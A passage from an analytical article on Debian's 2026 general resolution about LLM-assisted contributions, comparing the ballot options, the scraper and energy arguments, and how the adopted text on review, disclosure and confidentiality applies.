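Under choices 1 and 7, a contributor could not have sent an LLM-written patch straight to Debian, but a Debian maintainer could have imported the patch if the upstream project had accepted it first. This exemption would have moved some of the reviewing from Debian to upstream projects.

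Geiger's list of covered work mentioned official communication but not bug reports from individual users. He called the list non-exhaustive, however, and the proposed sixth point ended its own list with "etc.", so the proposal could be read either way. Choices 3 and 7 both mention bug reports, but they differ when an LLM only points out a confusing paragraph and the reporter rewrites it. Choice 7 allows this as criticism, while choice 3 rules out any "LLM assistance" with a message. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *LLM Usage in Debian* raised this example and thought such help should be discouraged but not always banned.

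Choices 1 and 7 explicitly mention translations. Choice 3 is harder to apply to a translated manual, because its rule covers "messages to humans" and its examples are all conversation or blog posts. The rule arguably doesn't cover a manual, though the moderators would have made the final decision.

These rules would have affected contributors who write poor English most when they sent messages. In the same Hacker News discussion, a reader quoted a clause from choice 3 that let such contributors write in their own language and leave translation to others, and said that nobody would be shamed for mistakes. The ballot text doesn't include that clause. Contributors could still have written in their own language, but with no promise that anyone would read it. The GCC and Rust policies, which Spreemann used as models, are more generous. GCC exempts translation for personal use if the contributor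 verifies it. The Rust Project accepts machine-translated messages if the contributor discloses the translation, although it prefers to see the original as well.

Simon Willison, a programmer, worried in the Hacker News discussion that choice 1 would exclude a fix for a security hole if an LLM had helped to find the hole. He called that "clearly a bad policy" and wanted Geiger to clarify the wording. The ban applied to contributions "written" with an LLM's assistance, so it might not cover a fix that a person wrote. But an LLM that finds a bug will usually also explain its cause and suggest a remedy, so the person who writes the fix has had help with more than finding the bug. Geiger did not resolve this in the final text. Spreemann avoided the problem by allowing the use of LLMs for research and analysis.

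### A judgement that would have been hard to revise

Verhelst objected to choice 1 mainly because it ignored LLMs that might exist in future. He blamed AI companies for disregarding licences, overwhelming websites with requests and using vast amounts of energy and cooling, but he saw no technical reason why anyone building an LLM had to do these things. He had concluded from his own experiments that LLMs could make programmers more productive in some niches. He wanted any statement by Debian to allow for change, but choice 1 would have put a judgement about today's LLMs into a document that Debian deliberately made hard to amend. Just over a quarter of the voters who expressed a preference could have blocked a later repeal.

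Three of Geiger's four grounds could weaken with time. Courts or legislators may settle the copyright question. A company could train a model on works it has permission to use and run it on renewable energy. LLMs make fewer packaging mistakes as they improve, and an agent that builds a package and corrects its own errors already avoids some of the faults Geiger described.

His community ground is different because it may grow stronger as LLMs improve. The better an LLM is at packaging, the less a newcomer has to learn before submitting something that works, and the longer it may take others to notice what the newcomer hasn't learned. A developer worried mainly about this would have had a reason to want a lasting ban. But the proposed sixth point didn't distinguish between the grounds, and would have applied just as firmly if only the other three had been sound.

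The projects that inspired choice 7 were more tentative. GCC's developers will review their policy by the start of 2027. The Rust Project describes its rules for LLM-created code as an experiment and is collecting information on whether people who use LLMs learn anything and return to contribute. Choice 7 had no review date, but a simple majority could have replaced it. Verhelst conceded that if Debian wanted to ban LLM-assisted contributions, amending the Social Contract was probably the best way.

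## Proposals to discourage LLM use without forbidding it

Choices 6 and 8 encouraged contributors to avoid LLMs "where practical" but left the decision to each person. Tobias Frost, who wrote choice 6, listed several concerns without ranking them. Holger Levsen, who wrote choice 8, considered climate damage a sufficient reason by itself. More voters ranked each proposal above "None of the above" than below it, but both lost to choice 5.

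### Choice 6: a preference for human authorship

Frost wrote choice 6 (proposal F) as a position statement. His concerns included copyright, privacy, the origin and quality of generated material, the health of free software communities, and the long-term effects of relying on AI-generated content. He therefore wanted Debian to encourage "human authorship, collaboration, and technical understanding". Contributors would still have been responsible for everything they submitted. Frost also warned them not to give confidential information to outside AI services.

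Frost treated disclosing the use of generative AI as a courtesy that would let colleagues who disliked such work avoid it. He did not intend disclosure to subject the work to different standards. He also left contributors and maintainers free to refuse AI-assisted work, and expected them to resolve any conflicts through Debian's usual processes. These ideas fit together awkwardly, because contributors who disclose LLM use as a courtesy risk having a maintainer reject their patch for it.

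Choice 6 resembles choice 5, which Frost seconded. Both encourage disclosure without requiring it and hold all work to the same standards. The main difference is that choice 5 credits generative AI with substantial gains in productivity, while choice 6 recommends avoiding it. Six developers seconded choice 6, fewer than seconded any other proposal. Frost did not mention energy, the climate or scraping, which many critics of LLMs in Debian cared about most.

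### Choice 8: the climate as a deal-breaker

Levsen argued in choice 8 (proposal H) that LLM use speeds up the destruction of the planet's ecosystem, and that anyone who accepts this should regard it as a deal-breaker. He objected to the people promoting LLMs, the way they train models, the resources this takes, and their economic and political motives, but not to the technology itself, which he called "just maths and enough training material". He thought it self-evident that developers should care about the climate in their Debian work, since all of Debian's users live on Earth.

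He condemned the use of resources but not the people who use LLMs: "Fight the game, but not the players." He also acknowledged that LLM use is hard or even impossible to detect, and that Debian can't impose rules on upstream projects. For these reasons he made the text "just a position statement".

The title calls LLM use a deal-breaker, so it is odd that the proposal only asks people to avoid it where practical. Levsen proposed no penalties because LLM use is hard to detect, but he could still have asked contributors to stop altogether. Geiger proposed a ban in choice 1 despite the same difficulty, trusting developers to follow it in good faith.

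Choice 8 attracted 17 seconds, the most of any proposal. A proposal needs only five, so the other 12 had no procedural effect and were probably meant to show support. According to Debian's record, nine of the 17 seconded nothing else on the ballot. The other eight had very different views on what Debian should do. They included Geiger and Jackson, but also Andreas Tille, who had seconded choice 2, and Jonathan Carter, who had seconded choices 4 and 6.

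### Vernon's case against AI companies

Matthew Vernon, one of the nine, had replied to Nussbaum's draft in February with a broader ethical argument. He wrote that the organisations behind generative AI behave unethically and try to make everyone else complicit. Their scrapers, which download web pages automatically, ignore the instructions that websites publish for such programs and imitate human visitors to make blocking harder. The companies then offer products that answer questions directly, so fewer people visit the original sites. Vernon thought this deprived volunteer communities of helpers as well as visitors, because some people who came to a site to learn something used to stay and help.

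He also blamed the companies for the environmental effects of new data centres, the rising price of computer hardware, fake nude images of real people, and the bogus security reports that free software projects receive. He suspected that many AI services were not yet profitable and that their owners wanted people to depend on them before prices rose. He objected to the claim that workers will lose their jobs to people who are better at using AI, because he thought it scared people out of asking whether they should use AI at all. He wanted Debian to take a clear stand against generative AI and encourage other projects to do the same.

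This is an argument for a boycott, so it doesn't depend on whether LLMs write good packages. It applies best to a contributor who pays one of these companies, gives it data or helps make its products seem normal. But some of the harms on Vernon's list come from users. Debian can reject a bogus security report without discouraging a developer who uses an LLM carefully.

Russ Allbery, who seconded choice 6, explained a different ethical objection in May 2025, during the debate on whether AI models could count as free software. Allbery regards copyright as a compromise that gives creators control of their work for a limited time and then gives the work to everyone. He thought that training a program to recognise cats was probably a fair use of cat photographs, because it takes little from each picture and doesn't compete with the photographer. He argued that LLM developers analyse works in depth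 so that their models can produce similar ones. This puts the developers in competition with the creators, so he thought they should ask for consent.

Some developers had replied that people also learn from other people's work without asking. Allbery answered that people have rights and can leave their employers, whereas letting computers learn this way means, in practice, letting corporations do it on a huge scale. This was his own moral position, not a legal claim, so a court ruling that training is legal would not refute it.

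### What scrapers did to free software websites

The evidence for Vernon's complaint about scrapers is strong. Philipp Kern (2026), who works on Debian's servers, explained in his February blog post *What is happening with this "connection verification"?* that several Debian sites run on old software that starts a new process for every request. Scrapers sent so many requests that the web server had no capacity left, and visitors waited a long time to connect. Some requests, such as those for a history of who last changed each line of a file, also took a lot of computing power to answer.

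Debian's administrators put proxy servers in front of the affected sites. A new visitor's browser now has to run a short JavaScript calculation to get a cookie that lets it in. Kern found that most scrapers didn't run JavaScript at all, so a simple redirect would probably have worked as well as the calculation. Search engines didn't run it either, so the administrators had to create a list of legitimate crawlers to let through.

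Some defences against scrapers also shut out contributors. Debian's continuous integration (CI) site publishes the results of automated tests on packages. In December 2025 Nadzeya Hutsko (2025) told a Debian mailing list that a filter was blocking the internet address of anyone whose browser reported running on Windows, macOS or iOS. The administrators had added the filter because bots were scraping the site and overloading its login page. They unblocked Hutsko's address by hand, but Hutsko still couldn't open the site on a phone without risking another block for the whole network. Phoronix, a Linux news site, reported that Debian had also restricted public access to its CI data because of LLM scrapers.

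Other free software projects had the same trouble:

- **GnuPG**, an encryption program, blocked large ranges of internet addresses because its bug tracker couldn't cope with tens of thousands of scraper requests. Its developer Werner Koch gave this explanation in a message that Walton (2026) quotes in *Can't reach dev.gnupg.org*.
- **Sourceware**, which hosts GCC and other programming tools, began to protect two of its services in April 2025 with Anubis, a program that makes browsers solve a small puzzle. Lyon (2025), in *scraperbot protection*, quotes the announcement by Mark Wielaard, who wrote that Sourceware's administrators did not like having to do this. Around the new year Sourceware needed stricter checks for about two weeks, and the GNU project's website was often down in the same period, according to an exchange that Ingo (2026) continued in *Can't reach dev.gnupg.org*.
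- **The Free Software Foundation (FSF)**, whose sites were also under attack, refused to use Anubis. FSF's *Our small team vs millions of bots* compares the puzzle to cryptocurrency mining and classes any program that makes unwanted calculations on a user's computer as malware.

Establishing who runs the scrapers is harder. Another participant in the *scraperbot protection* discussion pointed out that many of them use residential internet addresses, so a site that blocks those addresses also blocks real people. The use of these addresses also usually prevents administrators from tracing the traffic to a particular company. Their reports are good evidence that AI scraping harms free software projects, but they don't show that every AI company is equally responsible.

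The damage scrapers cause does not settle what the policy on LLM use should be. Kern had to deal with the scrapers himself and still seconded choice 2, which acknowledges the problem but allows LLM-assisted contributions.

### Energy: one session, one project and the whole industry

Levsen's claim that LLMs add to energy demand is sound. The International Energy Agency (2025), in *Energy and AI*, estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's total, and caused about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. The agency expected their consumption to more than double by 2030, mainly because of AI. These figures cover everything data centres do, including web hosting and video.

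Figures for generative AI alone are less reliable. *Watts and Debts of Agentic Frameworks* (2026), a plan for a study of software that runs AI agents, cites an earlier work for the figure that generative models use 29.3 TWh a year. The researcher Alex de Vries gave the same number in 2023 as a worst case for Google alone, if it answered every search with generative AI. The figure probably does not measure what the industry uses now.

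The energy that a single contributor uses depends heavily on the task. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of published estimates, gives these figures in watt-hours (Wh):

| Task | Reference estimate | Range | Estimates behind the reference figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 Wh | 7 |
| One coding-agent session | 321 Wh | 41–1,200 Wh | 2 |
| One developer's coding agents for a day | 2,150 Wh | 1,200–5,900 Wh | 2 |

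A coding session therefore uses over 900 times as much electricity as a short answer, though this ratio is very rough because it is based on only two estimates. If all 1,045 Debian Developers used coding agents at the daily rate for 250 days a year, they would use about 560 megawatt-hours, or roughly one part in 700,000 of what the world's data centres used in 2024. Most of them are volunteers who spend far less time on Debian than that, but the total also leaves out the many contributors who are not Debian Developers.

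Training a model takes far more energy than any one session. Meta reported training the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, for 30.84 million processor-hours on chips rated at 700 watts. That comes to about 21.6 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone, equivalent to about 67 million coding sessions at TokWatt's reference figure. In choice 1, Geiger conceded that individual sessions don't use massive resources, but argued that those sessions are possible only because companies have already used massive resources on training.

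Theodore Ts'o, a Linux kernel developer, had disputed this kind of reasoning in February, arguing that a model is trained only once, so each query's share of the impact of training falls as people make more queries (Ts'o, 2026). If a company is going to train the model anyway, a developer who refuses to use it reduces that impact very little. This is right about a model that already exists, but companies train new models because they expect people to use them, so a large enough fall in demand would affect later training even if one developer's refusal would not.

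Ts'o also noted that estimates of the water used by an AI query had ranged from 0.26 millilitres to a 16-ounce bottle (about half a litre). He thought that avoiding an LLM for code review, or even for writing whole programs, would probably save only millilitres. That is doubtful for coding agents, because if water use rises in line with electricity, his lowest figure for a query implies about a quarter of a litre for a session at TokWatt's reference figure. His comparison with clothing still holds, since by his figures a pair of jeans takes at least 4,000 litres to make, about as much as 16,000 such sessions.

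He then asked, sarcastically, whether Debian should ban software by maintainers who fly to conferences. Andrey Rahmatullin (2026), who later seconded choice 2, added that free software projects, including Debian, use more and more computing power for automated tests. Levsen responded to such comparisons in choice 8, saying he was tired of hearing that other activities are also bad for the climate and asking, "How is this even an argument?" If other people would not stop, he saw more reason to make up for their irresponsibility.

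Levsen is right that one source of emissions doesn't excuse another, but he didn't address whether it is consistent to object to LLMs while accepting the other sources. Debian's developers fly to conferences and run automated tests because they think the benefits justify the emissions. Those who find LLMs useful can make the same case, and Levsen would have to show that the benefits of LLMs are too small or that their total emissions are growing too fast. The growth in data centres gives some support to the second point.

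A contributor's choice of model also affects electricity use. *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (2026) compares three models on 45 real bugs in Python projects, using estimates of the electricity each model needs per token (a word or piece of a word) of output. GPT-5.3-codex fixed 82.2% of the bugs at about 2.4 milliwatt-hours per token, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 68.9% at about 6.7, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini fixed 26.7% at about 0.5. The model that fixed the most bugs therefore did not have the highest estimated use per token, though total use also depends on how much text a model writes. Levsen's text treats all LLMs alike, so it doesn't help contributors choose a less wasteful one.

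### Whether local models change the answer

Some of the objections apply mainly to services that companies run in their own data centres, and less to open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. In February, Nussbaum described the worst case as a proprietary agent that sends a contributor's work to a commercial provider, whose closed model was trained on data "acquired via dubious means". He saw some hope in combinations such as Mistral's Vibe agent and its Devstral 2 model, which people could host themselves if they had enough computing power. But he did not want the resolution to distinguish between proprietary and open-weight models, and noted that no other project's policy had done so.

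Local models can use very little energy. *AgentStop* (2026) describes tests of a coding agent using the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs. Each failed attempt used about 3 Wh, or 3% of the charge in a large laptop battery. But the agent fixed only 18.8% of the bugs. If successful attempts use about as much energy as failed ones, the agent used around 16 Wh per bug fixed.

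More powerful hardware can cancel out this advantage. According to *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a machine with two graphics processors running a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, drew an average of 1,406 watts while the agent worked on bugs one at a time. At that rate it would use about 350 Wh in 15 minutes, slightly more than TokWatt's reference figure for a whole coding session. The graphics processors accounted for only 56% of the power, so estimates that count them alone miss much of the energy. A commercial provider can also share its machines among many users, while a developer's own machine may serve only one.

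A contributor who runs a model at home can at least choose a renewable electricity supplier, and doesn't have to pay an AI company or send it any data. That weakens Vernon's charge of complicity, but Allbery's objection still applies if the model's makers trained it on other people's work without consent. They may also have used the same kind of scrapers that overloaded Debian's servers. To meet all of these objections, a model's makers would have to get their training data with permission and without overloading anyone's website. Slashdot's *Debian Decides* reported that, after the vote, one developer suggested that the next discussion should distinguish between local and cloud LLMs, partly because people might have more control over a local model's training data.

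### Whether Debian should make political statements

Hertzog shared most of these concerns but doubted that Debian should vote on them. He wrote that if he made the laws, he would forbid new data centres unless their builders also added enough renewable energy to supply them. He would ban scraping for training data, make AI companies document the data they had used, and create ways for them to buy properly sourced material. But he believed Debian's statements have "a negligible impact on policy-makers", and he didn't see how mentioning climate change in one would help. He also thought Debian had grown by concentrating on technical excellence and staying relatively far from politics, except in how it treats people.

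He therefore ranked choices 2 and 4 first, as the texts that most clearly permitted LLM use while acknowledging the concerns. He put choices 6 and 8 next, although they contained a political statement and he doubted the value of making one. He ranked them above choice 5, which was permissive but which he criticised for leaving the concerns out.

Hertzog and Levsen were partly arguing about different things, since Hertzog asked whether a statement would change what governments do, while Levsen asked what Debian's own contributors should do when others fail to act. Contributors who use LLMs less will save some energy even if the statement doesn't influence any government. But the saving from Debian alone would be tiny, so the practical case for choice 8 depends on persuading people outside the project. Someone who thinks it wrong to take part in a harmful activity, however small their share,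 can support choice 8 without expecting it to persuade outsiders.

In the 2025 debate on AI models, one developer recalled Debian's part in the 2000 licence change for Qt, a library that the KDE desktop depends on. Debian had kept KDE out of its distribution because of the old licence, so Qt's owners and KDE's developers had something to gain from a change. AI companies have much less to gain from Debian's approval. The same developer thought Debian would have a better chance of influencing them if other projects joined it, which Vernon also wanted.

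In 2021 a developer proposed that Debian sign an open letter about Richard Stallman's return to the board of the Free Software Foundation, which he had founded. Debian's constitution allowed this, but the developers voted to make no public statement. In 2023 they issued one on the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which threatened to impose new legal duties on people who write free software.

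Choice 8 doesn't mention scraping, which is closer to the second case than climate change is. Scraping directly affects Debian's work, and the project's administrators can describe the damage from their own experience.

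## Proposals to allow LLM use, and the text that was adopted

Choices 2, 4 and 5 let contributors use LLMs without asking them to avoid it. Lucas Nussbaum attached six conditions in choice 2. In choice 4, Pierre-Elliott Bécue offered a shorter set of guidelines and declined to recommend LLMs. Marc Haber's choice 5, which Debian adopted, mostly applies the project's existing standards to AI-assisted work.

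### The case for permission

Nussbaum wrote that many contributors find AI tools helpful for their Debian work, and ultimately for improving Debian. Haber argued that the tools, "when used responsibly", can save volunteers time, letting them spend more of it on work that requires expertise, judgement, review and collaboration. Neither gave figures for the time saved.

Bécue wrote that people already use LLMs and will continue to, and that a ban would do more harm than good and be impossible to enforce. He argued that Debian should therefore make contributors responsible for their work. This argument doesn't depend on LLMs being useful, so people who dislike them can accept it. That may be why Holger Levsen, who wrote choice 8, seconded choice 4. Johannes Schauer Marin Rodrigues seconded both choice 4 and the ban in choice 1.

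Supporters of permission could also cite the community's practice on non-free tools, which contributors may use to develop free software. Someone who replied to Nussbaum in February praised his draft for following that practice. Gard Spreemann started from the same tradition in choice 7 but reached a different conclusion because an LLM, unlike a text editor, can write part of the contribution. The precedent therefore supports letting contributors consult an LLM more strongly than letting them submit its output.

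Hertzog feared that refusing LLMs would put off newcomers, because he expected LLMs to help part of the next generation learn about computing, and even about Debian packaging. Matthias Geiger had predicted in choice 1 that newcomers who depended on LLMs would not learn.

In *Programming and GR 2026 002*, Wouter Verhelst compares LLMs with earlier ways of automating programming. The first programmers wrote instructions as numbers. Assemblers, and later languages such as FORTRAN and COBOL, let people write more readable code that the computer then translated. Some people expected COBOL to put programmers out of work, and others later expected the same of SQL, a language for querying databases. Both predictions failed, because telling a computer exactly what to do takes skill in any language. Verhelst expects LLMs to follow the same pattern.

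He also mentions that an assembler's translation loses nothing and that people can reverse it, which limits the comparison. An LLM has to guess at whatever a request leaves out, and it may produce a program that does something else. The history therefore supports allowing LLMs only if people review their output.

### Choice 2: permission on six conditions

Nussbaum began choice 2 (proposal B) with the drawbacks of AI. He mentioned the quality and legal status of AI-assisted work, the effects on society, free software and the environment, and the behaviour of scrapers. He then allowed contributions that an LLM had generated in part or in full, "provided the following conditions are met":

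1. The AI tool's terms should not conflict with distributing, modifying or using the output in Debian.
2. If the output includes other people's copyrighted material, contributors should verify that they have the right to submit it under the relevant open source licence.
3. Contributors take full responsibility for the technical merit, security, licensing and usefulness of their work. They should understand it fully and be ready to justify it.
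4. If a tool generates or substantially assists a significant portion of a contribution, the contributor should disclose this to the people who will read it. The condition covers mailing-list posts and bug discussions as well as code.
5. Contributors should discuss bulk or autonomously generated submissions in advance, and a human should oversee the process and remain accountable for it.
6. Contributors must not give non-public or sensitive information to AI tools that send data to untrusted providers.

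The final text called for more disclosure than Nussbaum's February draft but was less strict about credit and confidential information. Dropping the duty to credit copyright owners probably mattered less than it appears, because many free licences already require people to keep the original copyright notice.

As in February, Nussbaum used "must" only in the condition on confidentiality and "should" in most of the others. This makes the text ambiguous, because "should" normally allows exceptions, but he permitted AI-assisted work only if contributors met the conditions. It is therefore unclear whether a contributor who did not disclose an LLM's help would have ignored a recommendation or submitted work that Debian did not allow. The comparison page *Debian General Resolution* lists disclosure as required under choice 2, which is a defensible reading. It lists the same requirement under choice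 4, but that choice uses "should" without making disclosure a condition of permission.

The supporter who replied in February liked the amount of guidance in the draft but wanted a process for adding more, with specific advice for particular areas of Debian. Nussbaum did not add such a process, and the same six conditions would have applied to packagers, translators and members of the security team.

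### Choice 4: no endorsement, and a human who submits

Bécue opened choice 4 (proposal D) by stating that Debian does not endorse or recommend generative AI for software development, because of concerns about ethics, legality and copyright. His guidelines covered only work done specifically for Debian, not upstream work. He required all AI-assisted work to comply with the DFSG and asked contributors to mark it in a suitable place, such as the commit message or changelog. Contributors were also to evaluate the work sufficiently, understand it, and be able to explain and defend it.

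Under his most distinctive rule, contributors submitting work had to add any "Signed-off-by" line themselves, which usually certifies that a person has the right to submit a change. They also had to make their own OpenPGP signatures, which cryptographically show who sent a package or message, and explicitly submit anything that would go into production, such as a package upload or a change to a project's main branch.

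An agent could therefore have done all the work up to that point, but it could not have uploaded the result itself. The rule would have ensured that a particular person decided to submit each piece of work, even if they signed it without reading it, so nobody could have blamed a careless upload on an unattended agent.

Verhelst called choice 4 a weaker and more compact form of choice 2, and thought a careful reader could infer the missing requirements. Some can be inferred. For example, a contributor who has to comply with the DFSG also has to check for copied code. But choice 4 had no rule on bulk changes and did not mention an AI tool's terms. It did have a rule on signatures, which choice 2 lacked, and it was stricter about confidential material, since it ruled out all cloud-based AI for sensitive or non-public data, even if the contributor trusted the provider.

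### Choice 5, clause by clause

Haber wrote in choice 5 (proposal E) that Debian "neither endorses nor prohibits" the use of generative AI in making the software, packaging, documentation and other media it publishes. In practice this permits LLM use, because Debian's constitution lets developers make any decision about their own work and no other rule forbids LLMs. The title of Linuxiac's *Debian Says Yes to Generative AI, but Keeps Humans Accountable* (2026) goes too far, since the project declined to endorse generative AI. *Debian General Resolution* labels choice 5 "Neutral" but puts it at the permissive end of its scale, beyond choices 2 and 4. That placement makes sense if the scale measures how much a text demands of contributors.

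The text is not entirely neutral. It credits AI tools with substantial productivity gains and discusses only one drawback, legal uncertainty, at any length. Haber left out energy use, scraping and the conduct of AI companies, all of which Nussbaum had at least mentioned.

Contributors are expected to understand, review and test AI-assisted output, and to modify it where appropriate. The work must meet the same standards of quality, correctness, maintainability and legal compliance as any other contribution. Haber described uploading AI-generated material "without appropriate human review" as inconsistent with Debian's established practices. He encouraged contributors to disclose AI assistance but did not require it.

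He took no position on whether people can own the copyright in AI output or whether that output derives from the works in the training data. Contributors are expected to consider where their material comes from and to avoid anything whose legal status they "cannot reasonably justify". Debian's existing licensing rules still apply.

The confidentiality clause covers private communications, unpublished security bugs, cryptographic keys, credentials, and other non-public material about Debian, its infrastructure or its community. Contributors should ensure that none of this reaches third-party AI services unless the disclosure is explicitly authorised and consistent with Debian's security and privacy requirements. Haber addressed the clause to people who design "workflows", which is sensible now that many contributors use agents. An agent that can read a contributor's files may send a password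 to its provider without the contributor pasting anything. The clause doesn't cover models that run on a contributor's own computer, because they don't involve a third party.

According to Haber, people planning actions with a broad effect on the project, such as mass bug filing, sending patches in bulk, or large-scale code changes, should first seek discussion and consensus. A human should oversee any such process that is automated and remain accountable for it. Haber presented this as an established expectation, and for bug reports it is an old one. Debian's *PW#5-8* (1998), a mailing-list proposal, called for anyone reporting more than ten bugs on one topic to write to the debian-devel list beforehand, so that other developers could check that the bug was real and people would not unknowingly file duplicate reports.

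Debian's rules also covered automation before anyone used LLMs. Debian's mass-bug program fills in a bug report template for each package on a list and can send all the reports. Its manual refers users to the advice on mass filing in the Developer's Reference, a guide to good practice. The guide's editors added a mention of the program in 2019 (Debian, *Bug#483232*). Haber extended the old practice from bug reports to patches and other automated changes. He also asked for consensus, whereas the 1998 proposal asked only for a short message and choice 2 only for discussion.

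Haber concluded that generative AI is neither exempt from Debian's standards "nor subject to special rules" beyond them. His own text almost fits that description, but its encouragement to disclose applies only to AI, and its confidentiality clause singles out AI services, although the duty to keep secrets already existed.

### "Must", "should" and "expected"

The adopted text, choice 5, does not contain the word "must". Debian's developers are used to noticing this because the Policy Manual distinguishes "must" from "should". A package that breaks a "must" is generally not fit for release, while one that breaks a "should" has an ordinary bug. Debian's *Upgrading checklist*, a list of changes to the manual, includes a rule about patches that the editors strengthened from "should not" to "must not". A general resolution is not part of the manual, so these definitions don't formally apply to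 choice 5, but voters who knew them would have seen that it contains more recommendations than requirements.

| Subject | Wording in choice 5 | New or existing? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of generative AI | Debian "neither endorses nor prohibits" it | New, as Debian had no common position |
| Understanding, review and testing | Contributors "are expected to" do these | Existing practice |
| Disclosure | Encouraged, not required | New |
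| Licensing | Contributors "are expected to" take care | Existing rules |
| Confidential material | Contributors "should ensure" that AI services don't receive it | Existing duty, with AI services named |
| Mass actions | Contributors "should seek" discussion and consensus | Existing for bug reports, now broader |

Some press reports made the text sound stricter than it was. Linuxiac wrote that contributors "must not" share confidential material with AI services, and called the limits strict. Pogorelec (2026), in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, found little new in the policy, but thought that the rules on confidential material and bulk work and the refusal to take a position on copyright had real effect.

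The difference between "should" and "must" probably matters least for confidential material, because someone who leaks a security bug breaks the confidence of the people who shared it, however Haber worded his clause. The difference matters more for bulk changes. If a contributor sends fifty useful patches without the recommended discussion, other developers may well overlook it.

### Four cases under the adopted text

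Choice 5 allows a maintainer to ask an agent to update a package to a new upstream release, read the diff (the list of changed lines), and upload the package. The maintainer is also expected to understand the changes and test the package. If the release contains new files, the maintainer has to check their licences, as with any other update. Debian would like the maintainer to mention the agent, perhaps in the changelog, but they may leave it out. Under choice 4, they would have been expected to mention it, and also under choice 2 if the agent did a significant part of the work.

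A maintainer who uploads the same package without reading the diff falls short of what choice 5 expects. The text sets no penalty for this, and Debian doesn't automatically remove the package. Probably nobody will find out if the package works, but if it breaks, the maintainer has to answer for it and can't blame the agent. How much review a change needs is partly a matter of judgement, because the text uses the word "appropriate". A new version number needs very little, but a script that runs with full administrator rights on users' machines needs a lot.

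Pogorelec observed that Debian had "added no new gate" and had only restated that people should review their work. Sponsors and members of the security team still have the diff to examine, as they did a year earlier. This is a fair description. Bécue's rule on signatures would have gone further, since Choice 5 doesn't forbid an agent to sign and upload a package with the maintainer's key. Uploading a package that no human had reviewed would still violate the text, as would giving the key to a hosted AI service, but a maintainer could review the work and then let an agent on their own computer sign it.

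The third case involves an embargo, an agreement to keep a security bug secret until a set date so that software projects can prepare fixes. A developer who pastes details of such a bug into a hosted assistant goes against choice 5, unless someone has explicitly authorised it and Debian's security requirements allow it. Haber didn't specify who can authorise it. If the person who reported the bug, or another distribution that knows about it, set the terms of the embargo, approval from Debian's security team might not be enough.

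The three proposals differ on when a developer may give confidential material to an LLM. Under choice 2 it depends on whether the provider is trustworthy, and under choice 4 on whether the AI runs in the cloud. All three let the developer use a model on their own computer. Holding the developer responsible afterwards does little good, because nobody can take back the information once it has been sent, whereas Debian can replace a faulty package. As a sign of how carelessly people handle secrets, Pogorelec cited the security company GitGuardian, which counted 28.65 million new passwords, keys and similar secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025. She acknowledged that this doesn't measure how often people send confidential material to an LLM.

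If an agent has scanned the archive and is about to file 500 bug reports, its operator should first describe the plan to other developers and get their agreement. That number is fifty times the threshold suggested in the 1998 proposal. If the agent has misapplied a rule in the Policy Manual, one experienced developer can point out the mistake before hundreds of maintainers each have to discover it themselves. Even after developers agree to the plan, the operator is still expected to check the reports. Haber gave no minimum number, so someone whose campaign affects many packages can't rely on avoiding this requirement by filing only a few reports a day for months.

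### What force the policy has

The opening paragraph that Haber took from Nussbaum lets the position evolve without another general resolution. It goes back to a 2019 vote on systemd, the program that starts and manages other programs on most Linux systems. Debian's record of that vote contains nearly the same sentences.

Sam Hartman proposed the 2019 text as Project Leader. Kurt Roeckx, the Project Secretary, suggested that it might set policy or override the Project Leader's delegates, who hold posts such as Policy editor. Hartman disagreed, writing at the time that a statement of this kind had no more formal power than a mailing-list discussion, but that delegates were supposed to take the project's views into account. He preferred it to a binding rule because delegates who ran into problems could adjust the details without another vote.

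Hartman was explaining his own proposal, and people don't have to read Haber's the same way. But his explanation fits choice 5 well, because most of that option's clauses describe expectations and recommendations. The constitution lets delegates decide as they see fit, but says they should try to make good technical decisions, follow consensus, or both. The FTP team can therefore still reject a package whose licensing is unclear, whether or not an LLM helped to write it. Refusing every AI-assisted package would be hard to reconcile with the vote, and developers could overrule that decision with another general resolution.

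The text has more practical effect on arguments between contributors. It is now wrong to say that Debian forbids LLMs or that it recommends them. If a contributor can't explain their own patch, a reviewer can cite a sentence that the project adopted, whereas before August the reviewer could only have appealed to custom.

### How the position can change without a vote

A position can evolve after a vote, as happened after Debian's 2019 vote on packages that run background services, such as web servers. systemd starts a service using a short file called a service unit, while older systems use an init script. Under the winning text, packages "should include service units or init scripts", so either was acceptable.

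The Policy editors revised the manual the following month. According to Phoronix's *Debian Policy Updated Following Recent Systemd "Init System Diversity" Vote*, packages with services should now include a unit, and the editors encouraged a script only where there was no unit. In June 2023 a developer, Luca Boccassi, filed a bug report asking for units to become mandatory, because systemd was about to drop support for the old scripts (Debian, 2024). By September a participant in Debian's *Bug#1039102* (2023) thought the time was "ripe" for the change, and found that most packages technically violated the manual because its instructions were out of date.

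The change came in 2024 with version 4.7 of the manual, as Phoronix's *Debian Policy 4.7 Outlines Latest Packaging/System Guidelines* reported. Packages with services must now include a systemd unit, unless they are intended specifically for other init systems. Debian had moved from accepting either a unit or an init script to requiring a unit in a little over four years, without another developer vote.

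The position on LLMs could change in the same gradual way, in either direction. Contributors might disclose AI assistance so routinely that reviewers come to expect it, or LLMs might become so common that nobody bothers to mention them. Only another general resolution can replace or withdraw Haber's text, which Debian adopted in August 2026, but developers can agree on a different practice in the meantime.

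It will be harder to tell when developers have agreed on the LLM policy. The 2019 position concerned packages, and the Policy Manual's editors record each change to the packaging rules. Much of choice 5 concerns how contributors work, which the manual doesn't cover. Some of it might fit in the Developer's Reference, since the advice on mass bug filing is already there. The developers who changed the rule on units also had a technical reason that was hard to dispute, because systemd was dropping support for the alternative. A court ruling on copyright might have a similar effect on the LLM policy, but disagreements about ethics are unlikely to end that way.

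Before the result was known, Hertzog suggested that if Debian allowed LLM-assisted contributions, it should discourage the use of LLMs from companies that behave unethically, though he wasn't sure that any company behaved well. Under choice 5, developers can adopt his suggestion by consensus. If they can't agree, anyone who wants it can propose another resolution.

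## How the votes were counted and what they show

Debian's developers ranked the options, and the Project Secretary's software compared the options in pairs. Choice 5 won because, in each of its eight comparisons, more voters ranked it above the other option than below it. The Secretary published the totals for every pair, so readers can redo the last stages of the count by hand. The totals also show that voters were more open to restrictions on LLMs than the result alone suggests.

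### From 575 emails to 425 voters

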